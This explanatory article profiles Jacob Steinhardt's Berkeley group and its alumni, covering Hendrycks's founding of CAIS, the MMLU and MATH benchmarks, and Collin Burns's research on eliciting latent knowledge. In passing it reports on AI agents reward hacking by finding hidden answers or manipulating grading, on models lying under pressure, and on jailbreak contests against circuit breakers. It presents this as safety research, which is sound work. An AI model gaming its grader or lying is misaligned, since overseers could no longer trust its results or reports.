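# Jacob Steinhardt's former students and collaborators, and where they went in AI safety

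## Who belonged to Steinhardt's group, and what did it work on?

Jacob Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, where he has led a machine learning group since 2019. Much of the group's research is on AI safety, which aims to make AI systems reliable and keep them from doing harm. Several people who studied or published with him have gone on to prominent posts. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, and others joined OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Steinhardt's other former students and collaborators include Collin Burns, Alexander Wei, Erik Jones, Ruiqi Zhong, Alexander Pan, Meena Jagadeesan, Danny Halawi and Frances Ding. Not all of them were formally his students, and several of those who were also had other advisers.

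### From MIT to Berkeley

Steinhardt went to MIT expecting to become a mathematician. He drifted into cognitive science and robotics, and decided that both fields lacked foundations that machine learning might supply. He recalled in an Imbue podcast interview, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, that by 2011 he also thought AI would have a huge effect on the world within 50 or 100 years, but was unsure whether the effect would be good.

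Steinhardt took his doctorate at Stanford under Percy Liang, according to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. He spent his last two years there largely on learning from data that an adversary has partly corrupted, and the Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* gives the title of his thesis as *Learning from Untrusted Data*. One result concerns data sets in which most of the entries are fake. If two-thirds are fake, the real third may look no more plausible than the rest, but a learner can split the data into three coherent parts and train a model on each, and one of the three models will be right. Steinhardt told Imbue that this result surprised people more than anything else he did in those years, and that its practical significance was not totally clear.

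Before starting at Berkeley, Steinhardt spent four months at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with an AI safety programme, and six months at OpenAI. His time at OpenAI made him much keener on large experiments, because effects that show up in big models often do not appear in small ones. He started at Berkeley about six months before the Covid-19 pandemic, then put machine learning aside for about three months to work on the virus. At the time of the interview, most of his students had never been inside a computer science building on campus.

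Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that launched in October 2024, and runs it as chief executive alongside his professorship. Transluce makes open-source tools for examining AI models, including Monitor, which lets a user follow and steer the computations inside a language model. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, has a profile titled *Jacob Steinhardt* that lists monitoring AI systems, testing what they can do and tend to do, and forecasting among his current interests.

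### Four lines of research

Robustness is the group's oldest subject. A model is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those of its training. The plainest example is ImageNet-C, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing models) that Hendrycks (2022), in *Machine Learning Safety*, describes building with the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. They applied 75 corruptions, including blur, noise and simulated weather, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection. A model learns from clean photographs and then has to identify what is in the corrupted ones. Steinhardt did not work on ImageNet-C, but he and Hendrycks followed it with *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), for which their team collected three more benchmarks and tested seven competing hypotheses about what makes a model robust. With language models, the focus shifted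 to deliberate attacks, including the "jailbreak" prompts that Wei studied, which get a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Steinhardt gives the example of a newsfeed that gets credit whenever someone clicks on an article within a second. It will learn to supply articles that people click on, including fake news they later wish they had skipped. He suggested to Imbue that researchers ask readers again after 30 seconds of thought and again after a week, and measure how much their answers change. Pan later studied reward hacking in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. His dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, shows that an agent acting in a feedback loop can start to optimize for something harmful without further training.

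A third line of research examined what language models are doing, either from the inside or from their behaviour. Kevin Wang and four co-authors, including Steinhardt, traced the components that GPT-2 Small, a small early OpenAI model, uses to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Without examining models' internals, Zhong used language models to describe in plain English how two large bodies of text differ, and Jones searched automatically for inputs that make models fail.

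Steinhardt ran a contest in which people forecast the progress of AI. After a year, he reported that they had expected too little progress on capabilities and too much on robustness. (This comes from *Jacob Steinhardt* on Scene Wiki, an unofficial index to the blog Astral Codex Ten.) The group also built AI systems that make forecasts. Halawi was first author on one such project in 2024.

Steinhardt has grouped much of this work under measurement. He compares it to climate science, where decades of temperature records helped people see a heat wave as part of a trend. He wanted similar records for AI that would also show sudden jumps in ability early. That interest also explains why a safety researcher co-authored tests of general knowledge and mathematics such as MMLU and MATH, both led by Hendrycks.

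Some of the work fits none of these lines of research. Jagadeesan studies the economics of machine learning, including how competition among content creators affects what a recommendation system can offer. Ding worked first on fairness and later on interpreting neural networks, then moved to protein design.

### What a doctoral group does for its members

Doctoral students in American computer science normally join a professor's group, and the professor has a say in who is admitted. *Alexander Pan*, the Future of Life Institute's profile of one of its 2022 fellows, describes Pan as an incoming student with Steinhardt as his adviser. The two had presented a workshop paper together in 2021, so they probably began working together before Pan started his doctorate. This kind of selection makes an adviser's influence hard to judge, because an adviser who picks applicants already worried about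 AI risk will produce graduates who work on it even without influencing them.

Steinhardt seems to have given his students freedom in choosing problems. In *Re-examining Metrics for Success in Machine Learning*, Ding (2024) thanks him for encouragement to take time to find exciting problems and for support through each change of field. Steinhardt himself puts more emphasis on preparation. He told Imbue that building intuition in a new area can take a year or more, and that an adviser who doesn't plan for this is limited to what the students already know.

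Most of the teaching happens through work on joint papers. Steinhardt described sending junior students back to do things more carefully when they badly wanted to get a first paper out, and said this was never an easy conversation. He also thought students learn far more from one another than from any adviser, provided someone sets up ways for them to do so, and he was still working on that.

BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI laboratory to which Steinhardt belongs, publishes a showcase of its graduating students that lists their advisers, their research and the kind of job they want. Internships also help students find jobs. Wei (2023), in *Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments*, credits mentors at Microsoft Research and Meta's AI lab with giving the courage for bold career moves. Steinhardt's months at OpenAI may have helped students who wanted to work there, but that is a guess.

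### Advisees, co-advisees and collaborators

People outside the university tend to call anyone who published with a professor a "student", which covers three different relationships. A sole advisee is a doctoral student with one supervisor. A co-advisee has two or more supervisors, who may have quite different interests. A collaborator wrote papers with the group without being Steinhardt's doctoral student, and may have been an undergraduate, another professor's student or someone at a company.

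The table's last column counts joint papers listed under *Steinhardt, Jacob* in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications. Workshop and conference versions of a paper count as one. The index is incomplete (it lacks MATH, for example), so the counts are minimums.

| Person | Tie to Steinhardt | Other advisers | Degree and year | Joint papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Co-advisee | Dawn Song | PhD, 2022 | 8 |
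| Alexander Wei | Co-advisee | Nika Haghtalab, Michael I. Jordan | PhD, 2023 | 5 |
| Frances Ding | Co-advisee | Moritz Hardt | PhD, 2024 | 2 |
| Alexander Pan | Sole advisee | None | PhD, 2026 | 3 |
| Erik Jones | Advisee | None named in 2022; later ones not confirmed | Completion not confirmed | 7 |
| Collin Burns | Probably advisee; not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 4 |
| Ruiqi Zhong | Probably advisee; not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 8 |
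| Meena Jagadeesan | Probably advisee; not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | 4 |
| Danny Halawi | Collaborator | Does not apply | Does not apply | 3 |

The first three students' dissertations establish who advised them. Steinhardt chaired Hendrycks's committee with Song as co-chair, and the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks* lists the same two advisers. Ding thanks Steinhardt and Hardt as advisers, and they co-chaired the committee. A title page may not identify every adviser, however. Wei's lists Haghtalab and Steinhardt as co-chairs and Jordan only as a committee member, but Wei thanks all three as "my advisors" in the acknowledgements.

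Pan's website lists Steinhardt as his only adviser, as does *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), an unofficial list of that year's Berkeley theses. The evidence on Jones is older. He was in the same class of Future of Life Institute fellows as Pan, and the institute's *Erik Jones* lists Steinhardt as his only adviser. But his dblp bibliography, *Erik Jones*, includes work with Anca Dragan, another Berkeley adviser, who may have later supervised him alongside Steinhardt.

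It is harder to tell whether Burns, Zhong and Jagadeesan belonged to the group. Burns's personal page lists papers but no adviser or degree. Zhong published repeatedly with the language researcher Dan Klein, sometimes with Steinhardt and sometimes, as the ACL Anthology's *Ruiqi Zhong* shows, without him. Three of the five papers that Jagadeesan lists with Steinhardt also have Jordan as an author. Wei thanks a Collin, a Ruiqi and a Meena as labmates, which fits all three, but Wei had three advisers, so these labmates could have come from any of three groups. Co-authorship with Steinhardt doesn't settle the question, because Lisa Dunlap and Charlie Snell both wrote papers with him and took their doctorates under other Berkeley professors.

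Halawi was almost certainly a collaborator, but may not have belonged to the group. dblp's *Danny Halawi* lists three papers with Steinhardt, all from 2024, and Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt* lists one of them as a result of a project it funded him to carry out, so the two worked closely for a time. But Wei lists "Meena" as both a collaborator and a labmate, and "Danny" only as a collaborator. Ding's much longer list of friends and labmates doesn't include Halawi. The number of papers doesn't settle whether Halawi was a group member, because Ding, who was Steinhardt's student for years, has one fewer paper with Steinhardt than Halawi does.

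### Who gets the credit?

Hendrycks was co-advised by Steinhardt and Dawn Song. Song also co-wrote all eight of the papers that Hendrycks and Steinhardt share in ML Anthology, so the publication record can't separate the two advisers' contributions. Hendrycks had begun his own research before Steinhardt reached Berkeley in 2019. He and Kevin Gimpel proposed a standard test for anomaly detection (spotting inputs unlike anything in the training data) in 2016. When Imbue asked about the group's many data sets, Steinhardt said most of the credit should go to Hendrycks, who was collecting them before Steinhardt arrived and whom he expected to continue after graduating.

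Co-authorship doesn't fully show who shaped Ding's thesis. Steinhardt co-wrote the work on comparing neural networks and the work on protein models, while the chapter on fairness data came out of a project with Hardt and two others. But Ding's turn to biology owed much to Yun Song, a committee member who let Ding sit in on his group's meetings and who is not an author of the protein paper Ding wrote with Steinhardt. Wei's advisers overlapped within single chapters. Jordan and Steinhardt both worked on the one about matching markets, and Haghtalab and Steinhardt both worked on the one about jailbreaks. Crediting all of this work to Steinhardt's group would overlook the equal claims that Jordan's and Haghtalab's groups have to those chapters.

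The nine are only part of the group. ML Anthology has 62 entries for Steinhardt from 2021 on, including repeats, and 41 of them involve at least one of the nine. That share fell from all ten entries in 2021 to four of fourteen in 2025, as other people took their place. The others include Zitong Yang, now a doctoral student in statistics at Stanford, who worked with Steinhardt, Yi Ma and Song Mei while earning bachelor's and master's degrees at Berkeley. Another is Jean-Stanislas Denain, who wrote two papers with Steinhardt, one with Ding and one with Halawi, and is presumably the "Jean-Stanislas" among Wei's labmates.

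## How did Dan Hendrycks come to found the Center for AI Safety?

Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, the year he finished his doctorate at Berkeley. Most of the papers he wrote there with Steinhardt and Dawn Song were about finding what AI models get wrong. In 2019 they collected unedited photographs that image classifiers mislabel, and in 2020 they built ETHICS, a data set that tests whether language models can predict common moral judgements.

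Hendrycks then tried to set an agenda for the field with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which he published in 2021 with Steinhardt, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman. The paper covers four problems, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) summarises in *CAIS AI Safety Research* as withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering AI systems, and reducing the dangers of deployment. CAIS has since referred researchers who want to use its computers to the paper for suitable topics, which makes the paper the clearest link between the Berkeley group and CAIS.

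Hendrycks's most widely used work is an activation function, which is unrelated to Berkeley or to safety. An activation function is the small calculation that an artificial neuron applies to its input before passing on the result. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this one in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. ReLU, a common choice at the time, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so its graph has a sharp corner. GELU smooths the corner by multiplying the input x by Φ(x), the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. It turns 2 into about 1.95 and −1 into about −0.16, where ReLU would give 2 and 0.

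Hendrycks was an undergraduate at the time. In *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, a 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled having the idea for GELU in the first week of his first internship. He had wanted to write one ordinary paper before moving on to safety, which means he had chosen safety before he started his doctorate. The World Economic Forum calls GELU the default in nearly all leading models, including GPT-3.

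### MMLU and MATH

By 2020, tests of language models were quickly becoming too easy. Models beat people on GLUE, a language test from 2018, within a year, and on its harder successor about as quickly. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues responded with MMLU, a benchmark of subjects that people have to study, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law, and students collected the questions by hand from free sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam.

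Every question has four options. The prompt contains up to five solved examples from the same subject, followed by the question. The model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. One mathematics question uses invented units. If 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? Each bap equals 5/3 yaps, so 42 baps equal 70 yaps. Each yap equals 4/7 of a dap, so 70 yaps equal 40 daps, which is option C.

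*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions. The model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options, and puts the final result in a box. A program compares that result with the correct one, allowing for different ways of writing the same number. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must find how many different pairs he can choose. He can take two yellows (1 way) or two different colours out of four (6 ways), so the answer is 7.

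| | MMLU (2020) | MATH (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15,908 | 12,500, including 7,500 for training |
| Subjects | 57 | 7 |
| Best model at release | UnifiedQA, 48.9% | GPT-2 with extra mathematics training, 6.9% |
| Non-specialists | 34.5% (online workers) | 40% (a student who disliked mathematics) |
| Experts | 89.8% (estimate) | 90% (a three-time Olympiad gold medallist) |

The human scores are rough. For MMLU, the expert figure combines 95th-percentile marks from each exam, with educated guesses where the team had no marks. Hardly any one person could match that figure across all 57 subjects. The MATH scores come from six university students who each had an hour to do 20 problems by hand.

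Size made a big difference on MMLU. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 43.9%, while the versions with 13 billion or fewer did about as well as guessing. Size helped much less on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a score of 40% would take about 10^35 parameters, so they concluded that models would need new algorithms.

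Models improved far sooner than that trend implied. Hendrycks noted in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that AI systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2024. He attributed the recent gains on MATH to training data that companies had generated for the purpose, and expected MMLU to stop guiding frontier development once scores reached around 90%. The leading models have since passed that mark, and neither benchmark is now useful for distinguishing the best of them. In January 2025, CAIS and the data company Scale AI released a much harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. They offered prizes for expert questions and kept ones that were difficult for existing models.

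### From a doctorate to a nonprofit

Hendrycks set up CAIS with Oliver Zhang. Its main backer became Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker where Steinhardt had briefly worked. Open Philanthropy had already supported Hendrycks's doctorate through a fellowship. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile on a personal website, puts Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS at at least $6.6 million. According to the profile, Hendrycks called Open Philanthropy his organisation's "primary funder" in a 2023 Boston Globe interview.

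Hendrycks justifies CAIS by arguing that preventing extreme risks takes more than technical work. In the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, he writes that the organisation therefore works across academic fields, with public and private bodies, and with the general public. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that its staff can move on to a new subject once they have had their impact on the old one. He may have preferred a nonprofit because, although a professor could have done the research, it would have been harder to combine an academic post with running computers for other people's projects and campaigning for legislation. This is an inference, because in both places he described CAIS's strengths without comparing it to a university job.

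### Research, computers and courses

CAIS rules out research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. One project that fits this rule is representation engineering, in which Hendrycks and his colleagues look for the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty or harm, and then adjust it. Most safety training instead rewards or penalises a model's answers. Hendrycks has credited a paper by Burns as part of the inspiration, so this work also draws partly on research from Berkeley.

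"Circuit breakers" apply the same idea to jailbreaks. Researchers train the model so that its internal activity breaks down whenever a harmful pattern appears, which leaves an attacker with nothing usable. Hendrycks described a contest in 2024 in which several hundred people had tried to jailbreak 25 models. After about three days and perhaps 20,000 attempts, nobody had broken the three with circuit breakers, though Hendrycks said it wouldn't surprise him if someone did the next day. The contest also allowed only single prompts, and an attacker who can hold a long conversation with the model has more ways to break it.

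CAIS still makes many benchmarks, several of them about danger or dishonesty. WMDP, which has Alexander Pan as a joint first author, contains 4,157 questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or launch cyberattacks. Researchers also use it to test ways of removing that knowledge from a model. MASK (2025) tests whether models lie under pressure, and CAIS researchers and their co-authors used it to show that larger models knew more but weren't more honest. CheatBench (September 2026) covers reward hacking, which is also one of the Berkeley group's subjects. It measures how often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult, for example by finding hidden answers or manipulating the grading.

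Much of the other work at CAIS helps people elsewhere do safety research. CAIS lends a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs (AI processors) free of charge. The service is meant for researchers outside industry who can't afford experiments on large models, according to its *compute cluster* page. CAIS also offers a course called *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, based on a textbook that Hendrycks published in 2024, and an introductory course on Coursera. It has run fellowships for philosophers and for people studying AI's effects on society. Its newsletter had reached issue 74 by June 2026.

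### The statement on extinction

CAIS became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside threats like nuclear war and pandemics. More than 500 academics and industry leaders had signed by that September, according to Time, and CAIS now counts over 700 signatories. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bill Gates and Song, Hendrycks's other doctoral adviser, also signed.

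Hendrycks gathered the signatures over about a month, starting with people he thought would sign without knowing that anyone else had. Next he approached people who would want to see two or three friends on the list, and then those who would need about seven. He thought a single email to everyone would have failed completely.

The signatures showed that people running the leading companies would publicly call extinction a serious risk. The one-sentence statement contained no policy and committed nobody to act, which made it easier to sign but gave governments little to act on.

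### Advice to companies and governments

Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, when it launched in July 2023. He had emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee there, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and that exchange led to his recruitment. He takes a salary of $1 a year and holds no equity. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, again for $1. His Schmidt Sciences profile, from about 2025, lists both roles.

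In 2024 he helped develop and promote SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions against them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Hendrycks continued to favour some regulation, and told Schmidt Sciences that governments should hold companies to their voluntary promises and make sure that AI chips go to legitimate users.

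His views on international politics changed more. In 2023 he told Time that without strong international coordination there would be a military AI race, with an 80% chance of a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. A year later he told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States and China were unlikely to cooperate unless something went badly wrong or nearly did. He suggested that the US subsidise domestic chip factories, partly because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off its supply of chips.

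Hendrycks turned that pessimism into a plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The plan has three parts: deter rivals from dangerous AI projects, keep weapons-related AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen the economy and armed forces. The first part relies on what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals can sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack, which gives each country a reason not to try.

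The three authors deny that they are calling for attacks. They compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, which described how mutual threats could prevent a war without recommending one. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a government can detect a missile launch but may find it much harder to tell how advanced a rival's AI project is, so it could attack too early or too late.

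### A new president and a Washington institute

CAIS expanded in this direction on 2 June 2026, when it announced the Frontier Security Institute in Washington. The institute is meant to help the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions understand and use advanced AI (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). It will start with the security of AI models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and the models' effect on stability between countries. Its leader is Isaac "Ike" Harris, who served 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. Its chief operating officer is Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Secretary of Commerce.

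The same announcement named Devin Kim the first president of CAIS. Kim had been an engineer at Scale AI and then an early employee of xAI, where he led work on research infrastructure and on tools for the later stages of training its Grok models. He now leads research, strategy and relations with policymakers, while Hendrycks remains executive director. Kim had already co-written two CAIS papers that spring, one on measuring AI wellbeing and the other on reducing covert political bias in language models.

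### Criticisms

One criticism is that benchmarks speed up capabilities research, because they give companies a score to improve. MATH is the clearest case, since it came with 7,500 training problems. Hendrycks and colleagues also released about five million computer-generated exercises and over 100,000 from Khan Academy, a free teaching website. Training on this material let a small model match one 130 times its size. Hendrycks said in 2024 that companies were probably training on the MATH problems, which would have cost them several million dollars to collect, and that he saw nothing wrong with this.

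He answers that any agreement to limit the pace of AI progress would need a way to measure it, including tests that go beyond human ability. But he wants models to keep scoring badly on tests of dangerous skills, such as making or manipulating viruses. He also thinks computing power and data drive progress far more than research ideas do, so benchmarks would have only a modest effect. These arguments are a better defense of MMLU than of MATH. MMLU has only a handful of practice questions per subject, whereas anyone could use the MATH team's exercises to build a better model, and helping people do so was one of the team's stated aims.

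His ties to companies attract a different criticism. Shortly before Hendrycks joined xAI, CAIS had warned in its newsletter that a new Musk company would intensify competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks told Time that he stood by the warning. He expected xAI to become a leading company whether or not he helped, and preferred to be there advising on safety. He receives a token salary and has no equity, so he doesn't gain directly if the company grows.

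That deals with money but not other kinds of influence, since an unpaid adviser can still lose access by criticising a company in public. The links also go beyond Hendrycks's own roles. Scale AI helped build Humanity's Last Exam, its chief executive co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Kim worked for both companies. None of this shows that CAIS has softened its position for either company, but it gives outsiders a reason to check what CAIS says about them.

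*The Prophet from Missouri* raises a similar concern about Open Philanthropy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The concern is that Hendrycks's funding and ideological ties are hard to reconcile with his standing as a neutral technical expert. This applies more to his policy advice than to his technical work, because anyone can run MMLU or try GELU in a new model and see the results, but nobody can test an 80% chance of catastrophe that way.

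## What did Collin Burns do at Berkeley, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in government?

Collin Burns has worked on much the same problem at Berkeley, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is how to get correct answers from an AI model when nobody can check them. Before that, he helped build the benchmarks MMLU and MATH, which only use questions with known answers. In April 2026 the US government picked him to run its AI testing centre, then replaced him almost immediately.

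### Looking for truth inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye, Dan Klein and Steinhardt tried to avoid two problems with how language models are trained. A model that learns to imitate people will pick up their misconceptions, and one that learns to please human raters may produce errors that the raters can't spot. The researchers looked at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and ignored what it wrote.

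Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

1. Take a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations for each.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference between the two versions would be their last word.
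4. Train a probe, which is a small formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe never sees a correct answer. Training simply adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

Loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is for consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5.

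If the probe gives the "Yes" version of the cat question 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2, the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if the probe gave both versions 0.5, and 1.45 if it gave both 0.9. To get an answer, CCS averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which gives 0.85, meaning yes.

If the two numbers are swapped, so that "Yes" gets 0.2 and "No" gets 0.9, the loss is still 0.05, but the answer is now wrong. A probe can therefore separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still label the true ones false and the false ones true. Burns and his co-authors tried both labelings on the test questions and kept the better score, which uses a little information from the correct answers. They also described a way to avoid using the correct answers in principle.

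They tested CCS on six models and ten data sets, which covered areas such as film reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. Guessing would score about 50%. The averages below leave out the model T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten data sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8% |
| Asking directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
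| CCS | 71.2% |
| A probe trained on correct answers | 83.7% |

CCS was only modestly more accurate than asking directly, but it was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In a test more relevant to safety, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This made little difference to most models, but with UnifiedQA, accuracy from asking directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while accuracy from CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The researchers had no way to test a model that was actively lying.

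### Is it really truth?

The swap in the cat example is a serious problem because it works for any question. A probe that answers "yes" to a random half of the questions and "no" to the rest can have zero loss, as long as it is consistent and confident. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). The loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect a probe to find truth. Their proof doesn't show that training would produce such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

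In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, and many probes distinguished the two words every time. In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues admit that these probes might only have been detecting whether the word Alice used matched the answer.

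A third experiment is harder to explain away. Alice answered some example questions correctly but always answered questions about companies incorrectly, because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final question, but when it was about a company, almost half the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given.

The Berkeley accuracy figures still stand, but this changes what they mean. CCS seems to find whatever differs most between the two versions of a question, and on ordinary data sets that is often whether the statement is true. In the Berkeley paper, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, with no consistency rule, scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore apparently came from the paired statements rather than the loss.

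In a 2022 essay, Burns suggested a possible answer to this kind of objection. Only a few features of a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the one that represents what the model itself has learned. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, arguing that keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and that each of those sets of beliefs could pass the same consistency test. They thought this likely but did not measure how many such features there are.

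### Weak teachers and strong students

By December 2023 Burns was at OpenAI, working on superalignment, the company's 2023–2024 programme on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Such systems might write a million lines of code that no human could properly review. This problem is difficult to study before those systems exist, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to supervise a large one, as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI.

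They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 72% and the copy with perfect supervision 80%, the student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it matches the copy.

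The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The student models almost always outperformed their teachers, but by widely varying amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language data sets | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised it from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
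| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each a bit larger than the last |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training on the conversations without the ratings, which added roughly 10–20 points |

The hope is that a student can do better than the labels it learned from because a large model already has a good internal representation of the task, and the labels only have to bring it out. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them, which supports this idea. But when the gap between teacher and student was large, too much training made the student worse, as it began to learn the mistakes.

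The confidence reward addresses that problem by letting the student keep its own prediction when that differs from the teacher's. It resembles the second term of the Berkeley loss, although Burns and colleagues connect it to older work on learning from partly labelled data. Their suggestions for future work are even closer to the Berkeley research. They proposed looking for answers that come naturally to the model and are logically consistent, because researchers can check for both without knowing the correct answer. Burns thanked Hendrycks, Steinhardt and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for "many formative discussions over the years", and Erik Jones and Ruiqi Zhong commented on drafts.

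The poor result on ChatGPT answers matters most for safety. Companies train assistants by building a reward model, which predicts human preferences, and rewarding the assistant for answers the reward model scores highly. Burns and his co-authors concluded that this approach will probably work badly for superhuman models without improvements. They presented their own fixes as proofs of concept, since none helped on every task.

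They gave two reasons why even the good results might be too optimistic. First, a future AI trained on human writing will be very good at imitating people, including their errors, whereas GPT-4 had no special practice at imitating a small model. Second, GPT-4 had probably seen people do many of these tasks in its training data, which won't be true of tasks people can't do. The team began to address the second problem with image models. A student that had never seen a labelled image still did much better than AlexNet, the older model that taught it.

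### Training without a teacher

Burns had been a member of technical staff at Anthropic since December 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, which Hansen looked up for the government technology news site MeriTalk. He co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) with 14 others. The paper takes the Berkeley idea much further by having a model label its own training data without any teacher. His co-authors included Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the OpenAI paper, and Fabien Roger, who had shown in 2023 that several different probes could satisfy the CCS loss.

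Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together. It scores each set as follows:

Score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The constant α balances the two parts of the score. For example, two different answers to the same sum, both marked correct, would be a contradiction. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could get a high score by giving every example the same label.

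ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, uses the model to find the most likely label given the rest, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the new label if the score goes up. It also sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, which helps the search escape from a bad start, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

ICM did as well as training on correct labels at spotting errors in school mathematics and common misconceptions. It did better than training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. It was 80% accurate at telling which of two blog posts was written by a man, the same as training on correct labels, while five human annotators were about 60% accurate.

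Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, but it was better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so this is not direct evidence that people would like them equally.

The team used poems to demonstrate a limit of ICM. They decided that the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but didn't tell the model, and ICM did no better than guessing. Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in CCS. Searching for coherence turns up concepts that are already prominent in the model, whether or not they are the ones people want. That may be fine for "correct arithmetic", but it is less reassuring for "honest about its own plans", where nobody has the right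 labels to compare against.

### Later work on the same problem

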